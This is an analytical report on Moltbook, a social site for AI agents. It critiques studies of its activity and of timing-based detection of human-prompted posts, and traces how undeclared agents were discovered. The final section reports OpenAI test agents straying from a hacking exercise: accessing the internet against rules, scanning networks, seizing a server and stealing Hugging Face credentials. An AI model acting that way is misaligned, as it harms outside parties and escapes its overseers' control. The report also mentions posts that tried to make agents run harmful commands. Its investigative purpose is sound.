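| Luo and colleagues | 27 January–2 February | 86,497 | 20,894 |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 15,083 |
| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 | about 39,500 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 120,811 |

Holtz and Price et al. counted accounts that posted or commented, while the others counted only accounts that posted. People and scripts could also post, so none of the totals is a count of agents.

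### Conversations

Holtz found that 93.5% of comments in Moltbook's first days had no reply. Comments had an average depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5, where depth 1 is a comment directly under a post and depth 2 is a reply to that comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a longer period and found that 85.6% of threads contained no reply to a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. The API often left out deeply nested comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues fetched only 7,243 busy threads in full, so the real threads were probably somewhat deeper, but the missing comments are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

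The studies also measured reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that go both ways. A link runs from one account to another if the first has replied to something the second wrote. Holtz's network had 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs of accounts. The difference, 6,899, is the number of pairs with a link in each direction, so:

reciprocity = 2 × 6,899 / 70,145 ≈ 0.197

Price and colleagues got about 1%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues got 3.3%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Price and colleagues counted only comments placed directly under a post. If Pip comments on Juno's post and Juno replies to that comment, the network in their study has a link from Pip to Juno but none back, unless Juno also comments directly on one of Pip's posts. The posts missing from their sample would lower the figure further.

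Reciprocity is also a poor measure of how the typical account behaved, because a few accounts did most of the replying. In Holtz's network, the average account replied to 11.7 others, but the median account replied to only one. A single account that comments on posts by 3,000 others and gets replies from 30 of them would add 2,970 unreturned links.

In Holtz's data, the first comment came after a median of 24 seconds. Comments could come this quickly even if no agent was watching the site constantly. If 6,000 agents each visited once every four hours at random times, one would arrive every 2.4 seconds on average.

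Zerhoudi and colleagues think the instructions explain much of the shallow conversation. They compared the site's activity with 41 archived copies of its instruction files and found six changes in 40 days. Daily posts fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file on 1 March. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Spam and publicity were also changing quickly, so this before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of each edit. But it gives a good reason not to treat the early threads as a limit on what agents can do, since an agent told to read the feed, comment and leave will rarely hold a conversation.

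The accounts were also not independent examples of agent behaviour, because thousands of agents with different owners were following the same file. An edit to that file could change what they all did within hours.

### Attention and votes

Upvotes were even more concentrated than posts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every account has the same amount, to 1, where one account has everything. Price and colleagues calculated 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Li and colleagues cite another study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

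Attention is very unequal on human platforms too, but Moltbook's software made it more so. Zenity found that some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" list for over 17 days and that several had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Agents fetched the same list on each visit and commented again, but if an agent upvoted a post a second time, it cancelled its first upvote. In the exposed database, an account called KingMolt had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. The vote totals are therefore poor evidence of what agents preferred to read.

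### Comparisons with human platforms

As in human social networks, a few accounts on Moltbook produce most of the activity, and any two accounts are usually only a few links apart. Holtz warns that both patterns also appear in many networks that involve no socialising, so they don't show that agents form communities as people do.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms, as cited in the studies |
|---|---|---|
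| Average distance between accounts | 2.91 links | Longer on Facebook in the early 2010s |
| Returned links | 1% to 20%, depending on the method | 22% of follows on Twitter; 30–60% of interactions on Reddit |
| Depth of threads | At most 5 in the first days | Often 10 or more on Reddit once a conversation develops |
| Authors in their own threads | 91.4% of authors never return | Reddit authors take part in 30–40% of their threads |
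| Downvotes | 0.016% of comments have one | 10–20% of votes on Reddit |
| Exact copies | 34.1% of messages | No figure |

Several rows compare different things. Twitter's 22% refers to people who follow each other, who may never talk to each other. The row on authors compares a share of authors with a share of threads, and the row on downvotes compares a share of comments with a share of votes. Holtz and Zerhoudi et al. took the human figures from older papers and did not collect comparable Reddit data. The differences in thread depth and downvoting are probably too large to result from the different methods, but the difference in reciprocity is uncertain.

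It is hard to say how unusual the 34.1% figure for copied messages is without a comparable figure from human sites. Spam is common on those sites too, but moderators delete much of it before researchers collect data.

### Copied text and harmful posts

Holtz found the copies by comparing whole messages. The most frequent, a complaint about "drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times, and the second most frequent advertised a Trump-themed memecoin. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, or about 7.5%. Either way, a few repeated texts can distort any site-wide average.

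They may have distorted Holtz's measure of vocabulary, for example. In most languages, a word's frequency falls roughly in proportion to its rank:

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^s

In ordinary English, s is about 1, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common. On Moltbook, s was 1.70, so the tenth word was about a fiftieth as frequent. The calculation included the copied messages, and one looping phrase alone accounted for about 81,000 word pairs, so the higher value may not mean that agents write more formulaically than people.

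Moltbook became famous for agents that discussed their own existence, and Holtz reports that 68.1% of distinct messages used words about identity or the self. The list includes "think", "feel" and "being", so a message such as "I think the server is down" would count. Exame's lower figure of 5.4%, for the viral phase, came from a different sample and a narrower set of terms. The phrase "my human" appeared in about 9.4% of messages and is more distinctive of these accounts' writing, but anyone posing as an agent could easily copy it.

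10a Labs used a language model to sort posts by harm and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were classed as manipulative (12.88% of all posts), the category where the firm's experts disagreed most with the model's labels. The firm's definition of manipulation covers appeals to fear and demands for obedience, so it would also include much play-acting. The 1.48% classed as malicious is more reliable because a security specialist checked those posts by hand. They included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run harmful commands.

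The firm also found two spam campaigns, which reached about 5,000 posts in a single minute. Moltbook nominally limited each account to one post every half hour, so whoever ran the campaigns either controlled thousands of accounts or had found a way around the limit. A simple script would have been enough. Every total above counts such posts as agent activity, and separating them from the rest requires other evidence, such as the timing of each account's posts.

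### Agents and their owners

Each verification post on X linked an agent to a person's account, so Luo and colleagues could compare what the agent wrote on Moltbook with what its owner wrote on X. They began with the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February and removed those without a linked account or without usable text on either side. They also discarded the verification posts, because these follow a template. This left 10,659 pairs, about half the agents they started with.

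For each pair they measured 43 features in four groups:

- **Topics:** how often the text used words about subjects such as crypto, trading or philosophy.
- **Values:** moral vocabulary and political leaning.
- **Affect:** positive or negative tone, and words for emotions.
- **Style:** matters such as sentence length, vocabulary and capital letters.

For many of the features tested, owners who scored high tended to have agents that scored high too. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users.

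Luo and colleagues suggest that much of the resemblance between agents and their owners comes from everyday use, as an agent picks up its owner's language and interests from conversations and files. They point out that agents without a public bio also resemble their owners, and that agent-owner pairs matching on one group of features tend to match on others. The first is fairly weak evidence, because an owner can leave the public bio blank and still write a detailed SOUL.md, which outsiders can't see.

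A simpler explanation for some pairs is that the owner wrote or dictated the agent's posts, which would then resemble the owner's posts on X. Luo and colleagues tested whether accounts controlled by people could explain their privacy results and concluded that they could not. But their main finding would be expected whether agents absorb their owners' habits or owners post through their agents, so it can't show which was more common.

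Agents could also have influenced their owners' posts, though the paper rules this out on the grounds that the posts came earlier. On 7 February, the researchers collected up to ten of each owner's most recent posts, including any written after the agent had joined Moltbook. An owner who had spent that week posting about AI agents would match an agent that did the same, whichever started first.

According to the study, 34.6% of the agents disclosed personal information about their owners that was not in the agent's public bio. This information ranged from occupations to health problems and money troubles. A language model identified the disclosures, and some may be false because agents also invent facts. A false claim about an owner's health could still do harm, because the agent's profile links to the owner's X account.

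Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to disclose something. An increase of one standard deviation in resemblance raised the probability by 1.32 percentage points, for example from 34.6% to about 35.9%, so resemblance is a poor guide to which agents will disclose something. The resemblance is an average over thousands of agent-owner pairs, with about four posts per agent and six or seven per owner, and doesn't show that someone could use one agent's posts to identify its owner among many people.

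### Locating agents

Zenity tried to find out how many agents were active and where. It published posts on Moltbook with a link to a harmless page it controlled, and recorded the IP address of each machine that fetched the page. In less than a week, the page received about 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72.

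Zenity calls its count a lower bound, because spam soon pushed new posts down the feed. It estimates that a post stayed near the top for anywhere from less than a minute to ten minutes. An agent that woke every half hour would have had a chance of seeing a particular post that ranged from less than one in thirty to one in three. Other agents would have seen a post and ignored the link. The count could also be too high, because a home internet connection may change its address during the week, making one agent appear as two, and because a person could have clicked a link on a public page. Zenity says it recorded only agents, but an address alone wouldn't distinguish an agent from a person.

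The map shows where machines connected to the internet, which may be far from their owners. OpenClaw often runs on a rented server, so an agent that appears in Germany could belong to someone in Brazil. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through another computer, would also hide the location. Even a correct IP address usually identifies only an internet provider or hosting company, which may know who the customer is but won't normally tell a researcher.

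Zerhoudi and colleagues found IP addresses in data that accounts had posted on Moltbook, but an address in a post may not belong to the machine that sent it. Zenity collected addresses from its own server logs when agents visited its page, so it didn't need the agents' owners to cooperate. Zenity's method only works on agents that read untrusted posts and follow links in them, and an operator could avoid it by limiting which sites the agent may visit.

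## Telling autonomous posts from human-prompted ones by their timing

Every Moltbook post carried a public timestamp, so researchers could study posting times without the account owners' help. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management used the timestamps to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. Li concluded that people were behind most of the content that made the site famous, including the claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. That may be true, but the timing evidence for it is weak.

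### Measuring regularity

Li's argument is that an OpenClaw agent left to its heartbeat timer should post at fairly even intervals. People prompt their agents whenever they feel like it, which should make the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean, which puts fast and slow posters on the same scale. Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a CoV of 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give 1.35.

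The second version of the paper, dated 12 February 2026, covers 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Li left comments out of the calculation because an agent may comment when it is mentioned rather than when its timer fires. Li ignored gaps of less than a second as probable duplicates and required at least five posts per account, which left 9,838 accounts.

| CoV | Li's category | Accounts | Share |
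|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li counts accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, which gives 15.3% and 54.8%.

The second figure, 54%, is a share of only the accounts that posted often enough to classify. It represents 5,387 accounts, or 9.6% of all the accounts in the data, because 46,094 others posted too rarely. The abstract calls the classified accounts "active agents", which makes it easier to mistake the figure for a share of all Moltbook accounts. "Human-influenced" is also a much weaker claim than "human", since an owner might have prompted only three of an account's forty posts, and the agent might still have written all of them.

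Even a perfect measure of this kind would cover only the timing of a post, and not who decided its goal, content or release.

### What a timer-driven agent would score

The calculations here are simple arithmetic from the definition of the CoV and are not in Li's paper.

Suppose an agent wakes every four hours. It posts at five wake-ups in a row, finds nothing worth posting at the next nine, and then posts again. Nobody has prompted it. Its gaps are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours, with a mean of 11.2 and a standard deviation of 14.4, so its CoV is 1.29 and it counts as human-influenced. (The version of the standard deviation meant for samples gives 1.44.)

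More generally, suppose an agent posts at each wake-up with probability p, whatever it did before. The average gap is then 1/p wake-ups and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so over a long record:

CoV = √(1 − p)

For the CoV to be below 0.5, p has to be above 0.75.

| Chance of posting at each wake-up | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | Regular |
| 75% | 0.50 | On the boundary |
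| 50% | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 25% | 0.87 | Mixed |
| 10% | 0.95 | Mixed |

The timing measure classifies an agent as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. Oddly, this means that an agent looks less autonomous when it uses more judgement about whether to post.

The CoV also depends on the interval between wake-ups. An agent that posts six times a day could have a four-hour timer and post every time, which gives a CoV of 0, or a 30-minute timer and a one-in-eight chance of posting at each wake-up, which gives a CoV of about 0.94. Li assumes an interval of four hours or more, but at least one copy of Moltbook's instructions set it at 30 minutes, and Luo and colleagues call it configurable.

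Li's own results suggest that many agents were not on a four-hour timer. The median account in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour timer allows only six visits. An agent could have posted twice on each visit, but if the second post came half an hour after the first, its gaps would alternate between 0.5 and 3.5 hours. That gives a CoV of 0.75, which is too high for the group. These agents probably woke more often than Li assumed.

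In the simple model, the CoV over a long record approaches 1 as posts become rare but never exceeds it. A timer-driven agent can easily exceed 1 if something interrupts it. An agent that posts every hour from nine to five, while its owner's laptop is open, and then stops for 16 hours has a CoV of 1.77. The owner affected when the agent ran but didn't prompt any of the posts. Setting OpenClaw's active hours to the working day would have the same effect, and so would running out of credit with the model company every few days.

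### The shutdown as a test

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or prompted to test the method on, so the main check came from an outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for 44 hours by Li's account, and all agents needed new login tokens when it returned. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, reasoning that people who were actively running their agents would notice the site was back and log in again first.

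The shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and four days after it would have 36 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a CoV of 1.28. Even an agent that kept to its timer for the whole fourteen days would have scored slightly above 1. Li describes removing gaps of under a second, but doesn't mention removing the 44-hour gap.

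If Li left the shutdown gap in the data, most accounts that had posted regularly before the shutdown and returned within six hours would count as human-influenced, whether or not humans prompted their posts. The overall figure also includes accounts that posted only before the shutdown or only well after it, which have no such gap. So the accounts that returned early could have looked more irregular than the rest even if every agent had been on a timer.

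The comparison figure of 36.9% also seems out of date. The overall share of irregular accounts in the second version is 54.8%. The 36.9% is almost the same as the 36.8% in Li's version of 7 February, so it was probably carried over. With the newer figure, the difference falls from 51 percentage points to 33.

The paper also gives two incompatible explanations of which agents came back first. In one passage, human-run agents return first because every agent needed a new token. In another, the autonomous share jumps from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% on 3–6 February because timer-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their owners did. The two measurements may both be right, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the explanations contradict each other on whether timer-driven agents needed new tokens. If either order of return counts as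 support for the method, the shutdown was a weak test of it. An early login mostly shows that an owner was following the news about Moltbook, and that owner could still have left the agent to its timer afterwards.

The jump to 47.9% may also partly reflect the method. Li calculated it over a window of a few days, and a window that starts after the shutdown doesn't contain the long gap. Short windows generally hide irregularity too, which makes more accounts look autonomous. Li estimates that extending the study from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points.

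It is unclear how long the site was down. Li's start and end times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. The paper's introduction puts the start on 1 February, which would make the outage 44 hours if it began at the same time of day. But Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is correct.

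### What changed between the two versions

The version of 7 February covered 91,792 posts over ten days and required only three posts per account. It classified 7,807 accounts, 26.5% of them as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In the version of 12 February, those shares were 15.3% and 54.8%. Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and covering a longer period. Both choices are reasonable, but the 18-point rise in the human-influenced share shows how much the results depend on them.

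The earlier version also reported that other evidence agreed with the timing. Owners with no followers on X, who might have opened an account just for Moltbook, made up 18.3% of the most regular group and 28.5% of the most irregular. The average score for signs of human direction in the text, such as advertising or a report that a task was done, was roughly twice as high in the most irregular group as in the most regular. These relationships were weak, and timing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the text scores. Still, Li argued that they showed the method was detecting something real, because random variation in timing would not be systematically related to content or ownership.

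In the second version, both relationships disappeared. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for each, and neither result was statistically significant. By the earlier version's reasoning, this should have counted against the method. Li instead describes timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of human influence. They may be, since a person can easily advertise a token on a fixed schedule, but then the content and ownership data no longer support the timing measure, and the shutdown is the only evidence left for it. However, the second version used a cruder, keyword-based measure of content, which might have missed a real relationship.

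Another result reversed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, threads started by autonomous accounts drew an average of 24.8 comments, compared with 21.8 for threads started by human-influenced accounts, and Li suggested that agents preferred content from other autonomous agents. In the second version, autonomous threads averaged 14.7 comments and human-influenced threads 24.3, and Li suggested that people were writing posts designed to attract replies.

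Li also estimates how quickly a person's influence fades as agents reply to each other, with a "half-life" of 0.58 levels of reply for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. The estimate measures how the length of posts changes from one level of reply to the next. Human-influenced threads averaged 119 words in the opening post, 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those, while autonomous threads averaged 67, 68 and 38. I would not rely on the half-lives, because Li fitted a decay curve with three adjustable numbers, which can pass through almost any three falling averages, and the autonomous averages don't fall at the first step.

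Li says the study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis and charts, and warns in the author's note that errors may remain.

### Tracing six viral themes

For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, looked up the timing of the account behind it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Li classified a theme as probably started by people if the first account's CoV was above 1 or if the theme's share of content fell by more than half.

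| Theme | First account's timing | Share before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Human |
| Crustafarianism, the mock religion | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Human |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Human |
| "My human" | Too few posts to tell | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Moltbook's instructions |
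| Secret languages | Too few posts to tell | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme started with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the accounts that started themes had posted enough to classify. Chance could easily explain this result. Only 15.3% of classified accounts count as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

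The falls after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. The "my human" theme fell by a factor of almost four, more than consciousness, Crustafarianism or crypto. Li attributes that fall to a disruption to Moltbook's suggested topics, rather than to any change in what owners were doing, so a large fall doesn't require a human cause. Thousands of new accounts also joined after the shutdown, and their posts would shrink a theme's share even if its supporters posted as much as before. And if human-run accounts did return first, themes that depended on people should have become more common just after the restart.

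A theme can also take off from a later post than the first one to match its keywords. Li's keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match, at 19:25 UTC on 28 January, was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of Moltbook's first twelve days, describes a post from 20:34 the same evening in which an agent called Dominus asked whether it was experiencing anything or just executing instructions. Another agent later credited Dominus with a "76-comment existential spiral". Dominus's post seems more likely to have started the craze than the one Li traced.

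Li also relies on style. Li thought the founding post of Crustafarianism, which offered 63 seats for prophets, was too absurd and specific to be an agent's own work. But the conversations between copies of Claude that led to Truth Terminal had produced a mock religion two years earlier, without a human writing either side.

There is more direct evidence that people were behind some of the famous posts. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts, or found that the posts had never been on Moltbook. Such checks take longer than calculating a CoV, but they can settle individual cases.

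### Four accounts that flooded the comments

Timing was much more informative about four accounts: EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments in Li's first data set. Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 118,199 (99.8%) came on 5 February. That averages 1.4 comments a second over 24 hours, so software was certainly posting them.

The accounts also seem to have worked together. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, and the median time between their comments was 12 seconds. Three-quarters of these gaps were under a minute. The accounts mostly chose posts with fewer than 10 upvotes, and their comments appeared about 12 minutes after publication on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other comments.

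Li says at one point that this establishes a single human controller, which is a little too strong, because scripts with different owners could have read the same list of new posts and reached the same ones within seconds. Li also found the text of the comments more varied than an ordinary account's and concedes that this might point to several operators, though one operator could have used a range of prompts. A single operator still seems the best guess, because all four accounts became very active on the same day and then practically stopped. In the abstract, Li attributes the stop to an intervention by the platform, but the paper contains no description of one.

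The four accounts may have written much less than a third of all comments on Moltbook. Li's data cover only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments that Moltbook's counters showed for the fourteen days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February. The four accounts' 131,399 comments would be 3.4% of the 3.86 million, although they may have written others that Li didn't collect.

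Other accounts also flooded the site. ClaudeOpenBot left 8,337 comments in about ten hours, typically 2.2 seconds apart, and FiverrClawOfficial left 6,705, most often three seconds apart. Another 174,282 comments in the full data set had no author name. Li suggests that the platform was posting them automatically or that someone was hiding their source, but a fault in the data collection would also explain the missing names.

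None of this shows whether a language model was choosing what to do, since a scripted bot could have left the same comments.

### Irregular machines

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their 40 days of data and measured the gaps between all their actions, including comments. They classed an account as irregular if its CoV was 0.7 or more, and 99 of the 100 met that cut-off. They read this as a sign of automation, because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by pauses. The busiest account had 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Of the 545,833 gaps, 26% were shorter than a second.

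These accounts were clearly automated, yet on Li's scale a CoV well above 1 would suggest human influence. The comparison is inexact, because Li used only posts and the busiest 100 accounts are not typical. But it shows that irregular timing is normal for a machine that works in batches.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the accounts acted at random moments, in which case the gaps would follow an exponential distribution, with a CoV of exactly 1. The gaps didn't fit that distribution, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, and weaker than the sub-second gaps, because the researchers pooled the gaps from all 100 accounts. If some accounts acted about once a minute and others about once an hour, the pooled gaps would fail the test even if each account acted at random.

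Lewis used gaps of this kind to argue that particular agents were genuine. Lewis writes of Dominus's post about experience that "nothing in this post's timing proves automation." But that same night Dominus submitted two comments 0.43 seconds apart, the second 601 characters long. Lewis says signatures like this rule out human puppeteering. They do rule out a person typing each comment into the site, but a person could still have told the agent to join the discussion, or prepared a batch of comments with a chatbot and sent them all at once with a script.

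Li's method could not have used this evidence because it excludes comments and drops gaps of less than a second. Posts alone would rarely show a machine's speed anyway, since Moltbook allows only one every half hour.

Regular timing is therefore more informative than irregular timing. Few people would post every four hours, day and night, for a week, so a very low CoV over dozens of posts is good evidence that software controlled the schedule. It is much weaker evidence of an autonomous agent, because a scripted bot that posts the tide table every morning also has a CoV of about 0. Li considers the pattern difficult to fake because it would take sustained effort, but any computer can run a task every four hours, and Li acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that an operator could schedule prompts. A high CoV could come from a person who prompts at whim, an agent that seldom has anything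 to post, software on a laptop that is closed at night, or a script that runs in bursts.

The same goes for daily rhythm. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of unbroken activity were strong evidence of software because people have to sleep. A quiet night would have been poor evidence of a person, since an agent may have active hours or get fewer comments to answer at night. Tests across a whole population can still be useful because they don't need to identify which accounts are run by people. Luo and colleagues, for example, used indirect signs of automation to check that such accounts weren't producing their privacy result.

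### What a labelled test would need

Li acknowledges the lack of "ground truth labels" and suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. Such experiments would provide the error rates needed to convert 54.8% into an estimate of how many accounts people were steering.

Suppose that, of 1,000 accounts, 200 have owners who often prompt them and 800 run on timers. Suppose also that 80% of the prompted accounts have a CoV above 1, but so do 45% of the timer-driven ones, because of interruptions and batches. Li's rule would then label 160 + 360 = 520 accounts human-influenced. That is 52%, close to Li's figure, although the true share is 20%. These error rates are invented, and other rates could make Li's figure too low.

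A useful test would include at least four kinds of account: agents that run on a timer without prompting, agents whose owners prompt them at will, people who post by hand, and plain scripts. It would need to cover several heartbeat intervals, agents on both laptops and servers, and at least one outage. Whoever calculated the scores shouldn't know which account was which. About 400 accounts of each kind would be enough to estimate each error rate to within five percentage points.

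Each post should be labelled, not just each account, because most owners probably prompt some posts and leave others to the agent. Volunteers could identify what triggered each post from the transcripts and scheduled-task records that OpenClaw already keeps. The Bau Lab's researchers could have labelled Ash's Moltbook post this way, because they knew that Ash's owner had asked for it.

Researchers could also use labelled posts to test better measures than the CoV. The gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours are all multiples of four, which would be unlikely if a person had chosen the times, even though their CoV makes them look irregular. A researcher could estimate each account's timer and check whether its posts appear just after the timer fires. If an agent usually posts at ten past two, ten past six and ten past ten, a post at 11:47 probably had another trigger.

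Timing would best distinguish autonomous posts from human-prompted ones when the agent wakes at long intervals. If an agent takes up to five minutes to post after waking, a prompted post has about a 2% chance of landing in that window by accident on a four-hour cycle, but a 17% chance on a 30-minute cycle. Restarting the agent would shift its wake times, and the owner could still have written a post that arrived on schedule.

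## How undeclared agents came to light

Nobody could check the timing tests on Moltbook because nobody knew which accounts people were prompting. In a handful of other cases, outsiders eventually learned that an AI had acted and who was responsible for it, so we can see which traces revealed the AI and how long that took.

Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit and intended to hide that AI had written them. OpenAI, however, never intended its agents to interact with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, or an Australian government website. The agents strayed from tasks OpenAI had given them inside its own test systems, and OpenAI didn't know at first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

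To the target, a stray agent and a covert one both look like an unlabelled visitor. A company whose agent has strayed can search its own logs and may report what it finds, but a covert operator already knows what the agent did and has strong reasons to keep quiet. The laboratory cases therefore probably make covert agents look easier to trace than they are.

### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Zurich team posted AI-written comments there for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), to measure whether the comments changed people's minds. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* counts more than 1,700 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized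 AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some were written as if by invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. Ho (2025) reports that the team sent them a notice as "part of a disclosure step" in the study. On Saturday 26 April 2025 the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about it. In their announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), they said that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission.

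The team reported in its draft paper that no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments. Some readers may have had suspicions they didn't post in the threads. If anyone did complain, the complaint didn't lead the moderators to the experiment.

In a way, Reddit's software did better than its users, because its spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts (62%), according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of the 404 Media article. A shadowban hides an account's comments from everyone else without telling its owner. But a spam ban doesn't mean that the software had recognised AI writing, and nobody connected the banned accounts to each other or to Zurich. The 13 accounts that weren't banned may be the "over a dozen accounts" in The Week's report.

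Those accounts would have been hard to catch by their timing. The 13 accounts posted 1,700 comments over about 120 days, or roughly one a day each, which is an ordinary pace for a regular commenter. The researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them, so the accounts were closer to a person using a chatbot than to an agent acting alone. The experiment is good evidence that AI-written arguments can go unnoticed among human-written ones for months, but it didn't test whether an agent could manage its own accounts for that long.

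### Hugging Face and OpenAI

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, mostly over a weekend, and the company noticed it within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. No single alert was decisive, but several together pointed to a break-in.

The same post stated that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". Hugging Face was confident of this because it had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Its later technical timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. That pace alone doesn't rule out a script, but Hugging Face had reconstructed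 the actions from the agent's own logs, which were on a code sandbox, a temporary environment for running programs. These records were much closer to an operator's transcripts than to anything MJ Rathbun left on GitHub. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who worked on the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

Hugging Face used a language model to read the log. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

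Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it or who was running that model. OpenAI worked that out four days later, and its technical report of 26 August gives the sequence:

1. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw no link to Hugging Face.
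3. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August. Willison identifies the fourth step as when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

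The server name pointed to the owner. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had found it by 16 July, or whether anyone there could have recognised it as OpenAI's. Names of internal servers mean little to outsiders, and this one became useful when the two companies compared their findings.

OpenAI could have started investigating much earlier from its own records. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced this to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a server, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. OpenAI removed the agents' access and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks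 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as several missed warnings. The logs were good enough to identify the test, but the security incident managers didn't understand what the message board meant.

OpenAI's report also describes two earlier visits to Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent used a token (a password for programs) that one of the site's users had accidentally made public, and on 26 May other agents used six more such tokens to create a repository on the site. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions neither visit, and OpenAI says it has no evidence that the second was connected to the July attack. OpenAI's report came out 105 days after the first visit and 92 days after the second. An agent using a valid token looks much like the token's owner, so these visits probably gave Hugging Face much less reason for alarm than the takeover of its servers did.

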